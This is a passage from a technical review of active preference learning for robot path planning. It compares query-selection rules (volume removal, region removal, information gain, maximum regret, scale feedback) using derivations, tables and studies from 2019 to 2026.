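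Shorter trips are therefore expected, although the method does not guarantee them. For example, a user may accept a slower path through an avoid area because it follows a road. The acceptance figures are also hard to interpret on their own. Someone who clicked at random would accept about half of the alternatives and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of accepting none in 20 queries. Random clicking would probably also reduce the time ratio.

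Participants saw the times and the broken rules before choosing, so their answers were informative. They often decided that a rule they had drawn half an hour earlier was not worth the delay. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the 14% came from learning their preferences and how much from relaxing rules that were too strict at first.

Wilde and colleagues also report that the participants with the slowest initial specifications benefited most. They support this with a correlation of −0.88 between the initial time ratio and its change. Almost all of this correlation follows from another result, the fall in the standard deviation of the ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. Let r be the correlation between the initial and final ratios. The correlation between the initial ratio and the change is then

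(0.22r − 0.43) / √(0.43² + 0.22² − 2 × 0.43 × 0.22 × r)

If the final ratios had nothing to do with the initial ones, r would be 0 and the formula would give −0.43/0.483, or −0.89. If r were 0.5, it would give −0.32/0.372, or −0.86. The weakest possible value occurs when r = 0.22/0.43, or about 0.51, and it equals

−√(1 − (0.22/0.43)²) = −0.86

Because the spread had halved, the correlation had to lie between −0.86 and −1, whatever happened to individual participants. The reported −0.88 is consistent with both an r of about 0.1, where the participants' initial order is almost completely lost, and an r of nearly 0.8, where it is largely intact. The spread of the entropy ratio fell less, so by the same reasoning its correlation could lie anywhere between −0.70 and −1, which makes the reported −0.85 less predictable from the fall in spread alone.

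The fall in the spread shows that the specifications became more alike in how much they delayed the robot. Part of this narrowing was predictable, because people whose rules slowed the robot more had more time to gain.

### Contradictory answers

The noise-free learner could never detect a contradiction with a single task, but it sometimes can with several. Suppose a participant accepts a 30-second detour around an area on one trip but refuses a 10-second detour around it on another. If each path through the area uses one of its edges, the first answer requires a weight of at least 30 and the second a weight of at most 10, so no weight satisfies both.

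Four of the 31 participants gave answers that no set of weights could satisfy. More participants may have given wrong answers, because a wrong answer can still be consistent with the rest. Conflicting answers don't prove carelessness, since a participant may mind the area more on one trip than on another.

Despite this weakness, Wilde and colleagues defend the noise-free learner as fast, with substantial improvements within 20 queries. A learner that allows for errors would usually need more answers. The 2019 simulations partly support this. Region removal needed 17 queries to bring the median belief above 0.5 for a single task, whereas the 20 queries in the 2020 study had to cover all the tasks on the site. The 2019 paper ends by calling for user studies of the Bayesian method, but the 2020 study did not test that method with users.

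## Information gain, regret and later work, 2019 to 2026

Volume removal can favour questions that the user can answer only by guessing. In an example that Bıyık and colleagues gave in October 2019, a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal splits the range in half by asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, speeds that look the same to the user.

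### Subtracting the user's own uncertainty

Their alternative is to choose the query with the largest information gain:

H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty of a user with weights w, averaged over the robot's current belief about w. The difference equals the expected drop in the entropy of that belief.

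They prove in a few lines that identical paths maximise volume removal. Let a and b be the probabilities that the robot assigns to the two answers. Maximising volume removal then means maximising 1 − (a² + b²). Since a + b = 1, this expression is at most 1/2, which it reaches when a = b. Identical paths make both probabilities 1/2, so they get the top score. Under information gain, both terms equal 1 bit for identical paths, so their difference is 0, the lowest possible score.

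Bıyık and colleagues add that volume removal works in practice because its optimiser rarely finds the true maximum and settles on a more useful query instead. In their simulations, robots learned faster with information gain than with volume removal, and participants in their user study found the information gain questions easier. The method can also include a penalty for each question, and the robot then stops when no remaining question is useful enough to outweigh its penalty.

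### Whether region removal shares the flaw

The table compares three queries under the 2019 model of Wilde and his coauthors, with four equally likely regions and a user accuracy of 0.9.

| Query | Chance of the first answer under each region | Region removal score | Information about the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates two regions from two | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| Separates one from one, cuts the other two | 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 bits |
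| Shows two identical paths | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

The last row cannot occur when the two paths come from different regions. Region removal gives the first two rows the same score, although the first query is twice as informative. With 100 equally likely regions, a query that puts one region on each side and cuts the other 98 carries about 0.01 bits and still ties for the best score. This is a deduction from the published formulas, and neither group reported it.

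The rule of Bıyık and colleagues would not necessarily break the tie, because it measures information about weights. If every user answers with 90% accuracy, the second term of the formula is always 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 split. Any query with evenly balanced answers then provides 0.53 bits about the weights. When the second query cuts its two regions in half, half of that information is about where the weights lie inside a region, which does not affect the robot's path.

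Measuring information about regions would break the tie, but Golovin, Krause and Ray had already shown a weakness of this approach in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*. In some problems with n hypotheses, a learner that greedily maximises information about classes of hypotheses needs on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the best strategy. This happens because some tests are useful only in combination, and a learner that looks one step ahead misses them.

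They also show that a learner that ignores classes can use many more tests than necessary. Suppose one of n equally likely hypotheses forms its own class, the rest form a second class, and each test checks a single hypothesis. Testing the hypothesis that is alone in its class identifies the correct class immediately, but a learner that only tries to eliminate hypotheses may need n/2 tests on average.

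Their own algorithm, EC², links every two hypotheses in different classes and weights each link by the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. It picks the test expected to remove the most link weight. Its expected cost is at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the optimum, where p_min is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, this factor is about 15. A follow-up, *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016), defines a class as a set of causes that require the same action, which is similar to an equivalence region.

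### From regions to regret

Wilde's group soon stopped using region removal. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, write that in some problems any query updates the belief in only a few regions, so learning is slow. They also criticise volume removal and information gain for measuring progress in weights instead of paths. Their new rule is based on how bad it would be to confuse two candidate paths.

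Let P be the best path for weights w^P, and let c*(w^Q) be the lowest cost that any path achieves under weights w^Q. The regret of P under w^Q is

r(w^P, w^Q) = c(P, w^Q) / c*(w^Q)

If the user's true weights are w^Q and the robot drives P, the result is r times as costly as it need be. The robot samples a set of weight vectors, finds the best path for each, and shows the two paths that maximise

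b(w^P) · b(w^Q) · [r(w^P, w^Q) + r(w^Q, w^P)]

where b is the current probability of a weight vector. After the last query, it returns the best path for the average weights.

The earlier map with three paths shows the difference. Path A costs 100, B costs 80 + w₁ and C costs 60 + w₁ + w₂. The weights (w₁, w₂) = (40, 40) represent A's region, (10, 40) B's and (10, 10) C's, and all three are equally likely.

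| Pair | Sum of the two regrets |
|---|---|
| A and B | 100/90 + 120/100 = 2.31 |
| B and C | 90/80 + 110/90 = 2.35 |
| A and C | 100/80 + 140/100 = 2.65 |

The robot shows A and C because mistaking one for the other would cause the most regret. Under region removal, all three pairs would score equally, because each query separates two regions and cuts through the third.

Taken literally, the formula has its own problem with identical paths, because a path compared with itself has a regret of 1 each way, which adds up to 2 instead of 0. If the belief in C's weights is 0.6 and in A's 0.2, comparing C with itself gives a score of 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, while comparing C with A gives only 0.12 × 2.65 = 0.32. A program must therefore exclude such pairs or subtract 1 from each ratio. In the driving experiments, which used rewards instead of costs, Wilde and colleagues defined regret as 1 minus the ratio,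 which gives identical paths a score of zero.

### The tests against information gain

Wilde and colleagues used two measures of success. Weight error depends on the angle between the learned and the true weights:

½ · (1 − cosine of the angle)

It is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Path error is the cost of the learned path under the true weights, divided by the cost of the best path, minus 1. If the learned path costs 100 and the best path costs 80, the path error is 0.25.

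The comparison covered three simulated problems. Driver involves the Berkeley car on a three-lane road and has four features; the researchers chose it partly because information gain had done well there. Extended Driver adds features such as acceleration and minimum speed. Mobile involves a robot on a floor plan with 18 marked areas, which together with travel time make 19 weights. The researchers ran 200 repetitions of 10 queries. The simulated users followed the Berkeley noise model, while the regret learner used a constant accuracy of 0.85.

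| | Driver | Extended Driver | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight error | Lower with information gain | Little progress with either rule | Equally poor with both |
| Path error | About equal overall | Regret near 0 after 8 queries; information gain has a median of about 0.05 after 10 | Regret converges in nearly all trials after 5 queries; information gain reaches a median of 0 after 8, but a mean of about 0.15 |
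| Mean chance of a correct answer, regret | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Mean chance of a correct answer, information gain | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

On Driver, information gain learned the weights better than regret and had a slightly lower path error in the last two queries, although regret did better between the second and the eighth. On Extended Driver, information gain did better at first but stopped improving after the sixth query.

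The Mobile task was small, although its result looks the most impressive. For each of three pairs of start and goal, the robot had only 5 to 32 candidate paths. Five correct answers are enough to pick one path out of 32 if each answer halves the candidates, and these users were right 99% of the time. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform on maps with hundreds of regions or with users who often make mistakes.

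The figures for ease of answering also come from the Berkeley formula, which favours regret because regret selects pairs with a large difference in cost. People would plausibly find these questions easier, but none took part in the evaluation.

Region removal was not in the comparison either. It had beaten volume removal in 2019, and regret matched or beat information gain on path error in 2020, but neither experiment shows how region removal compares with information gain or regret.

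### Whether a result carries over to another task

Wilde and colleagues tested whether weight error or path error better predicts performance in other scenes. They generated 40 users and 200 estimates of each user's weights, then computed both errors in one driving scene and compared them with the path error in five others, where the second car started from a different position. Path error in the first scene had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the others, while weight error had a correlation of 0.28. On Extended Driver, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

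On Mobile, the case closest to the original factory floor, they found no correlation for either measure, so a good path for one trip did not predict a good path for the next. The weight of an avoid area matters only for routes that might cross it, whereas a feature such as speed matters in every driving scene.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) raise further doubts about the common measures for evaluating reward learning in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, first presented in 2022. They divide the measures into those that compare parameters, such as weight error, and those that compare rewards, such as path error, and argue that both kinds can mislead.

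For parameters, they prove that the loss in reward has no upper limit, however close the learned weights are to the true ones, unless both point in exactly the same direction. For example, suppose the user's weights are (1, 0) and the learned weights are (1, 0.01), an angle of about half a degree apart. Path X has features (K, 0) and path Y has (0, 200K). Under the learned weights, X scores K and Y scores 2K, so the robot takes Y. Under the user's weights, X scores K and Y scores 0, so the user loses K, which can be arbitrarily large.

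For rewards, they prove that a good result in training does not guarantee one in a new environment, where the reward obtained with the learned weights can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. In one of their examples, a robot drives smooth curves and trades path length against jerk. The user weights the two equally, while estimates A and B put 0.4 and 0.6 on length, so both are equally far from the user's weights. With one goal, A's reward is closer to the best than B's, but with another, B's path is as good as the user's optimum and A's is not.

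These are worst cases and hand-picked examples, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also ran experiments with random weights on three robot problems. The mean correlation between closeness of weights and reward was between 0.41 and 0.45. The mean correlation between training reward and test reward was 0.80 for a robot serving drinks, but 0.44 for the curved paths and 0.48 for the driving simulation. The driving figure is far below the 0.92 found in 2020. The two studies are not directly comparable, because they drew weights and scenes differently and the later one averages separate correlations for each user and scene. Still, the earlier finding that path error transfers well looks less secure. Wilde and Alonso-Mora recommend testing on several scenes, possibly chosen to be difficult.

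Both kinds of measure also require the true weights, which are available only for simulated users. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a score that compares a person's ranking of behaviours with the ranking that a reward function implies. In a study of 11 practitioners, participants chose reward functions that led to good behaviour 41% more often when they had access to the score.

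### A slider instead of a choice

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) brought the two groups together in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. The user moves a slider between two paths to show how strongly they prefer one. An error-free answer short of either end gives an equation, while a choice between the paths gives only an inequality. In the first small example of the detour and the direct path, choosing the detour implies only that w₂ is at least 2. Setting the slider halfway towards the detour implies that w₂ − 2 equals half of β, where β is the difference at which this user would push the slider all the way. The robot doesn't know β and learns it along with the weights.

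The paper's second comparison of information gain and regret uses a driving task with ten features. Both rules chose from the same 200 trajectories, and each run had 20 queries. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, and relative reward is the learned path's reward divided by the best possible reward.

| Query rule | Alignment, choice | Alignment, slider | Relative reward, choice | Relative reward, slider |
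|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Regret | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Here information gain gave better estimates of the weights than regret and equally good paths, so regret's lead on Extended Driver did not recur. The features, the noise and the number of queries all differed, and any of these could explain the change. Random queries were only three points behind on reward.

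In two studies with 18 and 14 people, a robot learned how to serve a drink. It predicted people's further answers better when it learned from slider answers than from plain choices, but people did not rate the resulting trajectories significantly higher, and they found plain choices slightly easier. Wilde and colleagues selected queries at random or by information gain in these studies and did not test regret-based selection on people.

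### Choosing what counts as the same behaviour

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, agree that learning exact weights can waste questions. They object to regret on practical grounds, because the rule requires an optimal trajectory for every reward function being considered. Dijkstra's algorithm finds one quickly on a graph. For the driving tasks, Wilde's group had to rely on a general optimiser that sometimes returned poor paths, so they kept a table of sampled paths to correct it.

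Their own method lets the designer supply a function f that scores how similarly two reward functions behave. The robot picks the query after which two weight vectors drawn from its updated belief are expected to agree most:

max over queries of E[f(w, w′)]

If f is the log probability of w under the updated belief, this becomes ordinary information gain. Ellis and colleagues tried versions of f that compare predicted answers, rankings of trajectories, or the reward functions themselves after removing differences that do not affect behaviour. They tested these on synthetic data, on a feeding task where the robot learned with one arm and performed with another, and on Reddit comments, where they applied preferences from a veterinary forum to a philosophy forum. Their method beat information gain in all three tests, but they did not compare it with regret.

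None of their versions uses equivalence regions, though the framework allows it. If f is 1 when two weight vectors share a best path and 0 otherwise, the rule maximises the expected sum of the squared beliefs in the regions. In the example with four regions, this sum starts at 0.25 and rises to 0.41 for the query that separates two regions from two, but only to 0.33 for the one that separates one from one, so the two queries no longer tie as they did under region removal. The rule again requires computing a best path for every sampled weight vector, which is feasible for a route planner.

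Ellis and colleagues also point out, citing a later paper by Bıyık and others, that information gain has no known guarantee of near-optimal performance. The 2019 paper had claimed one, but its proof used a property of fixed sets of queries, which does not by itself cover queries that depend on earlier answers. The new method has a guarantee only for choices of f that meet strict conditions, which common rules for choosing queries do not meet.

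### The field in 2025 and 2026

Methods still usually aim to gain information about the weights. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) list regret as a possible objective but choose information gain because it directly measures uncertainty in the weights. They do borrow an idea from regret-based methods, in that their robot samples different weight vectors, computes the best trajectory for each, and builds its queries from these trajectories. It also varies the environment, for instance by turning grass into gravel, to reveal differences that would not show in the original scene.

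An earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), shows that learning reward weights much more accurately can improve behaviour only slightly. Compared with the best alternative, the error in the learned reward was 84% lower on a grid and 97% lower on street maps, while the accuracy of the resulting policy was 5 percentage points higher on the grid and 1 point higher on the street maps. Policy accuracy on the street maps had started at about 90%, so there was little room to improve.

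Another way to avoid wasted questions is to change the robot's starting belief. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot first work out which features a person's demonstrations covered poorly. The robot starts with a flat belief about the weights of those features, keeps what it learned about the well-covered ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then uses ordinary information gain to choose queries, which focuses them on the poorly covered features. In simulation, this beat the standard approach by up to 30.8% when queries were few.

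Evidence is mixed on how well information gain works with many features. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), it needed 563 queries to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%, compared with 958 for random queries. But its advantage shrank as the number of dimensions grew, and at the highest number it needed more queries than random selection. This is more consistent with the Extended Driver result than with the 2021 result.

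*Improving through Interaction* (2026) criticizes information gain for a different reason. As the robot's estimate improves, information gain tends to select trajectories that earn the user almost no reward, so people see no sign that the robot is learning. Regret should have less of this problem, because both paths it shows are optimal for weights that are still likely under the robot's estimate.

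Some recent methods do aim at the decision itself. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) selects comparisons for clinicians by how much information they give about the share of patients for whom treatment is preferable, because that share alone determines the best policy. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes separate rules for learning a reward and for finding a good policy, and gives a regret bound for one of the policy rules. It learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons and is tested only in grid worlds.

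There is still a good argument for learning weights when the available options will change. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask people to compare outcomes of a whole allocation system, such as deaths on the waiting list and fairness. Because donor supply and clinical practice change, the researchers use hypothetical outcomes to learn weights that can be applied to policies not yet proposed. This took about 40 queries per participant. A warehouse operator who expects new routes or a new layout has a similar reason to want accurate weights, even if today's best path does not depend on them.
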